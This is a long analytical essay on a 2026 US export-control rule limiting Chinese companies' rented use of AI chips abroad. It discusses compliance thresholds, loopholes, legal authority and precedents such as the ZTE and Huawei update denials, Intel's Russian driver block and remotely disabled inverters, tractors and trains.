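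The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did warn suppliers that a data centre training AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, and that it could put a foreign company that did such training on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But a supplier that sees a red flag only has to ask questions, so a data centre whose Chinese customer had a plausible commercial purpose could carry on.

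The size of the rental trade is hard to establish. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of it to Chinese demand.

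Trade figures also suggest this. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. Import figures don't show whether the chips serve Chinese tenants, serve local customers or are smuggled on to China. At least some chips in Malaysia seem to have served Chinese tenants. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, one of the companies that carried training data there reportedly brought 80 terabytes, to develop models on American chips and take the models home.

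Chinese companies could also buy chips for their own subsidiaries abroad. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, as saying they had "very likely" done so at scale before BIS issued guidance against it on 31 May 2026.

### The Megaspeed allegations

Reports on the rule often mention Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, mentions an alleged Chinese spy with links to the company and says the US government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on an entity list. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* refers to an investigation and notes that the rule does not mention it. These are allegations, and even a listing would not prove them.

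The reports also disagree about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder. The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch, says he resigned amid the scandal days before the rule came out, while Mint still calls him chief executive.

Megaspeed would be good evidence for the rule if investigators showed that it had kept its chips outside China and rented them to Chinese companies. If the chips went to China, older controls already forbade that. Those controls also forbade the conduct alleged in another case that Mint connects with the rule, the smuggling to China of $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. The rental trade in Malaysia is a better argument for the rule than either case, because much of it took place openly.

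### What a supplier has to check

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. If a server maker wants to ship 100 new servers, each with eight H100s, to the operator of the 10,000 chips, the section covers the servers, the chips, and the associated software and technology, so a driver package could need a licence too.

The server maker then has to find out whom the data centre serves. The rule depends on whether the data centre's customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, regardless of where the data centre is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly summarises the rule as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

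Indirect customers also count, so if a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners rents the chips and resells the time to a Chinese developer, the developer's use counts. Katten says the control also covers a customer that trains models for a company from one of these countries, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. Read broadly, this could cover a local software firm that rents 800 chips, trains its own model and sells a copy to a company in Iraq, which is in D:5.

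According to the law firms, the test applies to the data centre, regardless of which customer the new servers are for. Even if all 100 were for the hospital group, the server maker would need a licence if it knew the operator was renting 6,000 other chips to the Chinese developer.

The EAR's broad definition of knowledge applies here too, and BIS expects the server maker to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the server maker knows of a forbidden use, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. Not asking, which usually protects a supplier, therefore works against it. A data centre that promises its tenants secrecy becomes difficult to supply, even if all its tenants are lawful.

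If the shipment needs no licence, the server maker must still warn the operator that a later change of customers may require one. The operator then can't plausibly claim it didn't know about the rule.

BIS also bars a supplier who knows of a forbidden use from relying on the EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content. BIS can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular items or customers, which lets the agency respond to a new workaround without rewriting the rule.

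### How many chips make 12 million

The control applies when the data centre provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With the rate in trillions, its TPP is

989 × 16 = 15,824,

and the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3.

The operator can rent up to 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence under this section. That allows it to rent out 94 of its 1,250 eight-chip servers. For a newer chip with twice the TPP, the limit would be 379 chips.

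WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is low for training the largest models. At 40% of their peak rate, 758 H100s would take about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But the same chips could adapt an existing model in much less time, or answer questions for many users. BIS says it wants to prevent both training and running advanced models.

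### Splitting the customers or the sites

An operator with a Chinese customer who wants 6,000 chips has an obvious reason to split the business into pieces of 750, and some ways of splitting it work better than others.

| Arrangement | TPP provided to Chinese companies | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer rents 6,000 H100s at one site | 94.9 million | Yes |
| Eight subsidiaries of that developer rent 750 each at the site | 94.9 million | Yes |
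| Eight unrelated Chinese companies rent 750 each at the site | 94.9 million | Lawyers' readings differ |
| The developer rents 750 at each of eight linked sites | 94.9 million | Yes |
| The developer rents 750 at each of eight unlinked sites | 11.9 million per site | Apparently not |

Subsidiaries don't help the developer because BIS looks at the ultimate parent. The developer could hide its ownership, but this would work only if the operator and the server maker didn't notice eight new companies with similar needs.

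It is less clear how the threshold applies to unrelated customers. WilmerHale reads it as covering everything that Chinese and other D:5 companies together receive at a site. Katten advises operators to track the amount for each customer group, which suggests that each group has its own allowance. BIS's summary refers to access for "an entity", in the singular, which fits Katten's reading slightly better. A cautious operator would apply the threshold to the combined total until BIS clarifies the point.

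How the rule treats divided sites depends on the links between them. BIS treats data centres as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This definition suits AI training fairly well. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so eight unlinked sites cannot easily train one large model together.

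It fits less well for running a finished model, because any one site can answer a user's question alone. To get its 6,000 chips, the developer could rent 750 from each of eight unconnected operators and distribute the questions itself. Each operator would be under the threshold and might not know about the others. The developer would pay more and have a less useful cluster. If BIS found out, it could try to close this route by informing suppliers individually.

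An operator that stays under 12 million TPP may still need a licence. BIS says that an older control, section 744.23, already requires one when a company from China or another of these countries buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A small data centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company provides only 9.5 million TPP, but the older control applies. If the operator in the earlier example cut the Chinese developer from 6,000 chips to 4,900, it would escape the older control but still provide more than six times the new threshold.

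Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating Chinese customers from the rest. The hospital group's own site could then receive new servers without a licence, but separation would not help the Chinese developer.

### Chips that were already running

The rule can apply to chips that are already installed because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR already controls. Whoever has the chips when their use changes must get a licence, even a company that bought the data centre years after the chips arrived.

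This reasoning works for an operator that starts serving Chinese companies after the rule took effect, but less well for one that was already doing so, because nothing about the use has changed. BIS gave these existing operators a 90-day transition period, and they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator that ignores the deadline may therefore not be breaking any clear rule, but it can expect much more difficulty buying chips. An operator with 10,000 H100s and no plans to expand may accept that difficulty.

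BIS's claim about the older control could be more dangerous for the operator. If the Chinese developer has been using 60% of the computing power since the chips arrived, BIS can argue that the original export needed a licence and that the operator, its supplier or both have been violating the rules for years. Anyone who knowingly services the machines would then risk violating General Prohibition 10. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

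BIS encourages companies with such arrangements to disclose them voluntarily. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. A company that discloses may get more lenient treatment, but it also gives BIS evidence for a reading of the 2023 rule that the company might otherwise have challenged.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", which BIS defines as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. For example, a Chinese shopping site can rent 5,000 H100s abroad to decide which shoes to show shoppers, if the supplier reports the site's identity, the amount of computing and the checks the supplier made.

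If the same company uses the chips to write descriptions of the shoes, it loses the exemption, because any system that generates text, images, video or software falls outside the definition. Operators may have difficulty telling the two uses apart, because they can see how heavily a chip is being used but usually not what a tenant is computing. A company can also switch from one use to the other by loading different software.

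Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The section exempts recommender systems, but according to the introduction, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Operators that depend on the exemption have good reason to ask BIS which is correct.

### Licences for five countries

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. BIS considers chips in these countries more likely than usual to end up with forbidden users. It can add other countries to the list. When reviewing each application, it will consider US national security, the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS.

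Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence. Their suppliers must instead send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, the product, the quantity and the total TPP, according to National Law Review (2026). The exception does not cover the data-centre control. An American cloud company can bring 5,000 H100s into Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one before renting more than 758 of them to Chinese companies.

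A Malaysian company that wants the same 5,000 chips for Malaysian hospitals must apply and wait. BIS may well approve, but the Malaysian company cannot promise its customers a delivery date, as its American competitor can. The exception makes sense if BIS trusts companies it can easily punish, but to a government trying to build a local industry, it looks much like protection for American cloud companies.

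Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that need a licence, with an exception for transactions among approved companies. Its inclusion probably comes from another part of the rule, which restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries.

BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences that go well beyond computing. They include import restrictions, Entity Listings, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status for the country in the export control system, and temporary export bans for the companies involved. An import restriction could hurt Malaysian exporters with no connection to AI chips, such as furniture makers, and so give the Malaysian government a reason to police data centres that it might not otherwise have. BIS has not said how much evasion would count as toleration.

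### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had divided the world into tiers. Companies could send advanced chips to 18 allies without a licence, while many other countries faced a cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). In most places a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

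WilmerHale compares that figure with the new threshold, which is less than half as high, but the two limit different things. The old allowance limited how many chips a buyer could receive, whoever used them, while the new threshold limits how much of a data centre's computing Chinese and other D:5 companies may use. The hospital group would have needed a licence under the old rule for 2,000 H100s in a country outside the listed groups. It needs none under the new rule, so long as its data centre has no large Chinese tenant.

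Under the new rule, BIS has stopped trying to ration computing for most of the world and has concentrated on one set of customers. This is an advantage, but BIS now has to find out who is using the chips, which is harder than counting them.

### How much it resembles a secondary sanction

The operator can keep its Chinese customer or its access to American supplies, a choice much like the one Executive Order 14114 gave to banks in Turkey and China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not put the Chinese developer on any list, and the operator may have no office, employee or bank account in the United States. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

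The legal basis is different, since section 744.24 applies only while the operator uses chips subject to the EAR. The section also sets a threshold, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case. The Russia order gave banks no safe amount.

Most large banks also had little Russian business to lose, whereas an operator in a haven country may have built its data centre for Chinese customers. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each H100, rented all year round, the 6,000 chips would bring in about $105 million a year and the other 4,000 about $70 million. A company will not readily give up 60% of its income because of a vague threat about future purchases.

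The operator's loss depends largely on whether it can find other tenants. If lawful customers would take the 6,000 chips at $1.50 an hour, dropping the Chinese developer costs the operator about $26 million a year, and it keeps its supply of new chips. If nobody else wants them, it loses the whole $105 million. The threat should therefore work best when computing is scarce and on operators that want to grow, and least well on an operator with a full building, old chips and a single Chinese customer.

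### Objections and replies

The burden on lawful customers is the easiest objection to support. The hospital group may have to wait for new servers because of another tenant, and the university may have to reveal its owners and purposes to a foreign supplier. Katten advises operators to add audit and termination rights to their contracts, and lenders to check export controls before they finance a data centre. Large companies can handle these demands more easily than a local firm renting a few dozen chips. Katten replies that most projects in places such as Europe can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. That is true, but it is less reassuring in the five listed countries.

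American companies could also lose sales. If operators in Southeast Asia stop expanding for Chinese customers, Nvidia and the server makers will sell fewer chips there. Supporters can reply that other buyers will take the chips, but that is true only while chips are scarce. Industry and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the US decided not to enforce it.

Chinese developers who cannot rent Nvidia chips may buy Huawei's instead, giving Huawei more money and more programmers who know its software. Operators abroad might do the same. They would take a legal risk, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that Huawei's leading Ascend chips violate export controls, but this matters little to a company that already expects no more American supplies. Developers in China may also be able to get some chips under licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review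 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews licences for certain chips, and Katten describes a limited case-by-case route for lower-performance chips going to China. The pressure to switch to Huawei is therefore weaker than it would be under a complete ban, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Sovereignty is the host countries' most serious objection. A Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer can sign a contract that is lawful in both countries, and a US agency can still forbid it. The US replies that the chips came with conditions, and that anyone who dislikes the conditions can buy other chips. This is a fair answer for new purchases, but a much weaker one for chips that an operator bought when BIS was telling the cloud industry that computing services were outside the EAR.

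Malaysia had begun to tighten its own supervision before the rule came out. Earlier in November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. These figures would help show whether chips have gone missing but would not identify the data centres' tenants.

China could respond by penalising foreign companies, as it did to EU companies when the EU listed two Chinese banks. If it punished operators for dropping Chinese customers, a Malaysian company could lose business in China by complying with the rule or in the US by refusing. The rule would then cost host countries more, giving their governments a stronger reason to resist it.

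### Whether BIS had the power to do this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers. WilmerHale doubts that the act clearly covers one foreign company's sale of computing services to another. BIS appears to have had similar doubts, because it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended the 2018 law to foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technologies through the cloud. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

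An opponent can argue that BIS would not have asked Congress for a power it already had. BIS can answer that agencies often want a clear statute to avoid lawsuits. It has also tied most of section 744.24 to shipments and transfers of chips, which are within its authority, so the opponent's argument is strongest against the parts that control the service itself. A company would have trouble testing this in court because the 2018 law exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging regulations.

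Passing the bill would largely settle the question of authority. But if it has not passed by the time a new Congress takes office in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

Neither the rule nor the bill gives BIS a direct way to see who is using a chip, so BIS has to rely on operators' records, suppliers' questions and informants. The location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act would confirm that an H100 was still in Malaysia, but not whether a Chinese company was renting it.

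## Software updates withheld from ZTE, Huawei and Russian users

The November 2026 rule covers drivers and firmware as well as chips, so an operator that loses its supply of new servers may also lose updates for the ones it has. Telephone companies faced this problem in 2018, when a US order stopped American companies from supporting equipment from ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network gear. In 2019 users of Huawei equipment nearly lost their updates too, and in 2022 Intel stopped Russians from downloading its drivers. These suppliers only withheld software, whereas some makers of inverters, tractors and trains have switched off working equipment.

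### The order against ZTE

In 2017 ZTE admitted that it had broken US export rules 380 times, by supplying American equipment to Iran and North Korea and by misleading investigators. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a denial order, which would have barred ZTE from any transaction involving items subject to the EAR and barred everyone else from supplying ZTE with such items.

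In two letters, one before the settlement (November 2016) and one after it (July 2017), ZTE told the US government that it had disciplined or would soon discipline a total of 39 employees and officials. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE sent them letters of reprimand only after BIS asked for evidence, and it had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of them. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the denial order, which was to run until March 2025.

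The part of the order most relevant to a data centre is its ban on servicing, which it defines as "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing". Nobody could service an American item that ZTE owned, or use an American item to service any other ZTE property, wherever it came from. A technician who used American software to test a Chinese machine in a ZTE factory would have broken the order. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) that the order also covered updates and patches for ZTE phones and network equipment already in use, because these depended on American software.

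ZTE had warned BIS in March that a denial order "would effectively destroy the Company". ZTE (2018) repeated on 20 April that its survival was at risk, and added that many American companies would suffer too. Meyer (2018), in *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*, reports that on 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors its major operating activities "have ceased".

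Missing updates can't explain such a fast collapse. ZTE built its products with chips from Qualcomm and Intel and sold phones that ran Google's Android, so without American supplies it could not make or ship much of what it sold. The operator of the 10,000 H100s already has its chips and sells computing, so it would still be running the day after the same order. The ZTE case is good evidence of what happens to a manufacturer that loses its components, but much weaker evidence of how fast update denial works.

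### What it cost ZTE's customers

Phone owners were the first to face losing updates. Telstra, an Australian operator, stopped selling 19 phones and three mobile broadband devices that ZTE made under Telstra's brand. It told business customers to expect no immediate impact. VoicePlus (2018), an Australian telecoms company, thought the biggest risk for existing owners was that Google could no longer release updates for their devices.

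Network operators had more urgent problems. BusinessLive's *ZTE trade ban fallout forces rethink at suppliers* (2018), a Reuters report, describes the effects on Veon, an Amsterdam-based company with mobile networks in several countries. Its Ukrainian subsidiary, Kyivstar, launched its 4G service more than two months late, using a part of the network that did not depend on ZTE. In Bangladesh, Veon nearly had blackouts because it could not complete network upgrades. A Veon executive said relief from Washington came only "at the 11th hour".

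The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, had negotiated that relief with the Commerce Department. It allowed existing networks and phones to keep working for about a month, until 1 August. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the permitted activities included updating software on phones on sale by 15 April, warning ZTE about security flaws, and making the related payments. The permission came in early July, after ZTE's customers had gone without it for about eleven weeks.

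Some of these customers then reduced their dependence on ZTE because they feared another ban, which cost ZTE business in the long term. Wind Tre, Veon's joint venture in Italy, had a €1 billion contract with ZTE for radio equipment. ZTE had to abandon more than half of the remaining work, and Wind Tre turned to Ericsson. Telefónica, the Spanish operator, also cancelled some contracts, although ZTE accounted for less than 5% of its equipment spending.

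### How ZTE got the order lifted

President Trump called the punishment too harsh and told the Commerce Department to find a way to get ZTE working again. A new settlement followed on 8 June. ZTE had to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its entire management team, and accept for ten years a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) ended the denial order on 13 July, after ZTE had paid, but kept the right to impose a new ten-year denial if ZTE broke the terms during a ten-year probation.

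The ban worked very well as coercion, since ZTE, a large foreign company, replaced its leaders within three months to satisfy an American agency. But ZTE could meet the demands and go back to selling phones. An operator that earns 60% of its income from one Chinese developer would have to give up most of its business to satisfy BIS, so it has more reason to hold out. A company also has less reason to settle if it doubts that the settlement will last. Several members of Congress wanted the ban on ZTE restored, and the Senate's defence bill would have required this.

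### Huawei's temporary general licence

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. American companies then needed a licence to supply Huawei with software, including updates for phones and networks already in use. This time BIS acted before the networks had problems, issuing a 90-day general licence four days after the listing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) let suppliers keep "existing and currently fully operational networks and equipment" working, including through patches and other updates, under contracts signed by 16 May. It also allowed "service and support, including software updates or patches" for phones, but only for models available to the public by that date. American companies could also tell Huawei about "security vulnerabilities in items owned, possessed, or controlled by Huawei" and work with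 it on standards for 5G networks.

The licence therefore still allowed patches for a Huawei phone released in April 2019 but did not cover one released in June. Suppliers had to certify in writing that each shipment met the conditions. The licence let BIS stop Huawei from selling new products with American software without immediately harming owners of older ones.

Some of those people were American. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said the licence would let operations continue for "existing Huawei mobile phone users and rural broadband networks", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019). Small rural carriers had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap, and they could not replace it in 90 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) extended the licence to 18 November, and further renewals extended it until August 2020. BIS then kept only a narrower permission for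 researching security and disclosing flaws.

Some carriers needed far longer than fifteen months to replace their equipment. The United States later set up a programme to reimburse carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC (2026), the American telecoms regulator, was still granting extensions to some participants that could not meet a deadline of 8 May 2026, seven years after the listing.

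If BIS put the operator of the 10,000 chips on the Entity List, it could issue a similar licence for updates to existing servers. This would protect the hospital group, but also the Chinese developer, because both use the same Nvidia drivers. BIS could limit the licence to servers used only by lawful customers, but the operator would then have to separate its tenants, and Nvidia would have to believe that it had done so.

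The permission to report security flaws, which outlasted the general licence, would help the operator even less. Huawei writes much of its own software, so it can try to fix a flaw that an American researcher reports, but the operator can't fix a flaw in firmware that only Nvidia can sign.

### What Huawei used in place of American software

Huawei could keep using the core of Android, which is open source, but Google could no longer license its app store, maps and other services for new Huawei phones. Huawei expanded its own app store and built replacements for the Google services that other companies' apps rely on. It began putting its own operating system, HarmonyOS, on phones in 2021, and in 2024 released a version that no longer runs Android apps.

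Huawei took years to replace this software and lost much of its phone business outside China in the meantime, although later US controls on its chip supply also contributed to that loss. The listing raised Huawei's costs, but it also left the United States with less to withhold, because Google cannot deny updates for software that Huawei no longer uses.

A data centre could copy only part of this. Its engineers, or those of a large Chinese tenant, could write their own versions of the higher layers of software, such as the programs that schedule work across many chips. They could not replace the signed firmware underneath, because the chips' designer had already chosen what software the chips would accept. Huawei had made that choice itself for the phones it designed.

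### Intel's driver block in Russia

Companies withheld updates from Russian users without an order like the one against ZTE. *In War and Peace* (2022), a study of how politics affects software, reports that Oracle announced it would end support for Russian users and that the database company MongoDB stopped selling software and cloud services in Russia. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, at first suspended some Russian accounts. The suspended users' past activity disappeared from view without warning, which surprised developers elsewhere who had been working with them.

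Intel suspended shipments to Russia in February 2022 and its business there in April. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Quietly Resumes Russia Support, Unblocks Software Downloads* (2023) cites Russian media reports that Intel began blocking driver downloads for users in Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Intel apparently identified these users by their internet addresses. Users got round the block with VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, or found copies of the drivers on forums and file-sharing networks.

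Intel's downloads seem to have become available again before anyone reported it. The Russian outlets Izvestia and CNews found on 11 January 2023 that they could reach Intel's download portal without a VPN. Unnamed sources told Tom's Hardware that Intel had restored access in the later part of 2022. Intel said only that there had been "no recent changes" to its operations, and that access to drivers was part of its warranty obligations.

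Other English-language reports add little confirmation. Vumetric's *Russians say they can grab software from Intel again* (2023), which copies an article from The Register, and TechSpot (2023) both rely on Tom's Hardware for the timing. The Russian outlets' tests provide separate evidence that downloads worked in January, but the claim that they had worked since late 2022 depends on the unnamed sources. Access was also incomplete. Users could get drivers through Intel's automatic tool, but direct downloads required an account that they could not create from Russia.

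Russian experts had argued that the block prevented Intel from honouring its warranties, which is a plausible but incomplete explanation for why Intel lifted it. Intel had the same obligations when it imposed the block in February 2022, and it has not publicly explained what changed. It may have concluded that the sanctions did not require the block, in which case it had over-complied and left Russian users without updates for months.

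A brief interruption to Nvidia's driver downloads shows how hard it can be to tell a deliberate block from a technical fault. On 23 October 2024, users in Russia and Belarus could not download drivers for Nvidia's GeForce consumer graphics cards. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (Volokita, 2024) reports that downloads still worked through a VPN. Access returned the next day, and www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributes the interruption to a probable technical error. Nvidia did not comment.

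### Why the harm comes later

Intel tells customers that they may not need new drivers if their system is working correctly, but that new drivers let them use new programs and hardware. An operator without updates therefore loses more as new products come out.

Security gets worse in a similar way. If a maker fixes f serious flaws a year, a device that stopped receiving updates t years ago has about

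f × t

known flaws that nobody has repaired. At eight a year, an illustrative figure, a server would have none on the first day and 16 after two years. Each fix the maker publishes for other customers also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find out what was wrong.

Many owners fail to install patches even when they can get them, so part of this risk would exist without denial. Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, let attackers read the memory of servers that used a common encryption program. According to *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024), about 300,000 vulnerable servers were online at the time. An official fix came out within a week, yet about 200,000 vulnerable servers were online six years later. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) adds that leaving a system unpatched can be a reasonable choice when a patch might cause problems and attackers seem unlikely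 to find the flaw. Update denial mainly affects careful owners, who lose this choice.

An ordinary company can protect an unpatched machine by disconnecting it from the internet. This is harder for a data centre that rents out its chips, because it has to let outsiders run their own programs on them. If a flaw in an old driver let one tenant read another's data, an attacker would only need to rent a few chips. The hospital group's patient records would be at risk because of a measure BIS had aimed at the Chinese developer. The developer would be at risk too, but with 6,000 chips to itself it could more easily insist on separate machines and a closed network.

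### The case for withholding updates anyway

Supporters of update denial can point out that it still costs the target money. For as long as it used the chips, the operator would have to obtain each driver, check that it is genuine, test it and install it on 1,250 servers without help from Nvidia.

The cost would probably be small if copies were easy to get. Five engineers at $100,000 each would cost the operator $500,000 a year, less than 0.3% of the $175 million that all 10,000 chips would earn at $2 an hour each. The engineers could even use Nvidia's signatures to check that nobody had altered firmware from an unofficial source. A small firm with its own server and no specialist staff has a harder time, and may run old software or install a fake driver from a forum.

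A better argument for denial is that withholding new features would hurt a developer of advanced models more than a hospital. The developer wants the latest software, which may require the latest drivers, while the hospital can run the same scan-reading model for years. Withholding security patches hurts both. BIS drew roughly this distinction for Huawei when it allowed patches for old phones but not for new models. Nvidia could do the same for the operator by issuing security fixes separately from new features, though it would have to maintain an extra version of its software. The developer would still look for a copy of the full version, which any Nvidia customer in good standing could supply.

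## Inverters, tractors and trains disabled by their makers' software

A maker can use software to stop a machine, whereas withholding updates leaves it running. Solar inverters in the Americas, farm machines that Russian troops had taken from a Ukrainian dealer, and Polish passenger trains all stopped working between 2021 and 2024, apparently because of locks in their software. The maker of the trains denies that it programmed them to stop. The locks seem to have depended on a machine's serial number, its region or the workshop that had repaired it. A chipmaker that wanted to disable only some customers' chips would have to rely on similar information.

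### Deye's inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. The Chinese company Deye sells inverters under its own name and builds them for Sol-Ark, an American company. Sol-Ark has reportedly had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States since 2018, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* (2024). Other dealers imported Deye-branded units anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court over the imports.

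On 15 November 2024 some of the imported inverters stopped working. A message on the screen told owners that they could not use the device in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, and gave a contact for each country.

Deye said that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all in the United States, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. Deye denied controlling them remotely, saying that each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised and shows the message automatically if the check fails. It cited safety as the reason, saying the units lacked the American UL certification and its contracts barred distributors from selling them in the US. But EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, noted that the messages also mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests a commercial reason as well.

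The check may well have been automatic, but the imported units had presumably passed it until then. If many failed at about the same time, Deye had probably changed something, such as its list of authorised devices or the inverters' firmware. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, an Ohio installer, solarken, had heard that a firmware update was responsible. BornCity reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which fits either explanation.

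Owners also reported shutdowns in Canada, Panama and Costa Rica, contradicting Deye's claim that the problem was limited to the United States. The evidence for Britain and Pakistan is weaker, because BornCity infers shutdowns there from the wording of the message.

Sol-Ark replied that the inverters were not its products, that it had no control over Deye, and that it could not provide the service apparently promised in the message. It offered the owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until 31 December, so those who accepted paid a second time to replace units that had worked a few days earlier.

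Deye could also unlock a device. A BornCity reader with a house in Costa Rica wrote that he had no power or water for 16 days until Deye sent him a code, and that he then needed more help to install the right firmware. His account is unverified.

Deye gave no exact number, so it is unclear how many lawful owners lost their inverters. Some American owners may have broken local electrical rules by installing an uncertified unit. But the Ohio installer said many did not know that theirs was a grey import, a genuine product sold outside the maker's approved channels. They had not signed Deye's contracts with its distributors. Lack of American certification did not justify stopping an inverter in Costa Rica.

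### Tractors taken from Melitopol

Russian forces captured Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in March 2022 and took 27 machines from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership. The machines were worth almost $5 million, and the combine harvesters cost $300,000 each, according to DW. The troops moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last located the equipment in the village of Zakhan Yurt, Farm Equipment (2022) reports. When the thieves tried to use the machines, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

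Nearly all of this comes from *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister that relied on one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. CNN wrote that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, but Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, says only that "some of the equipment" was disabled.

Reports also disagree about who locked the machines. Farm Equipment says the dealership did, while Bossinakis says John Deere did. This matters to a government that wants to copy the method, because a dealer who has just lost his stock needs no persuading to lock it, but a manufacturer may not want its customers to know that it can stop their machines.

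The lock seems to have stopped only stolen machines, and the reports mention no lawful owner who was affected. Agrotek knew which machines it had lost and could see where they had gone, so nobody had to guess from a machine's behaviour whether its user was a thief.

Bossinakis reports that soldiers were trying to crack the locks. CNN published its story at the start of May 2022, so it is evidence that the locks held for some weeks, but not of whether anyone later used the machines or sold them for parts. A locked combine still has an engine, a gearbox and tyres that would fit another machine. A locked H100 board would probably lose more of its value, because most of that value is in the chip.

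### Newag's trains

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-western Poland, ran eleven Impuls trains built by the Polish company Newag. In spring 2022 the first was due for the maintenance required after a million kilometres. An independent workshop called SPS had won the contract, according to London Reconnections.

Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains* (2023) reports that four trains failed after SPS had serviced them. According to RAILTARGET, a working train also stopped when staff coupled it to a stranded train to tow that train away. More than half of the railway's trains were out of service, so it had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced penalties of several thousand zloty a day. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

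SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to examine the software. The researchers concluded that it contained instructions to immobilise a train if, for example, the train had stood still for too many days or its GPS position matched that of an independent workshop, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* adds that reaching a million kilometres could trigger a failure.

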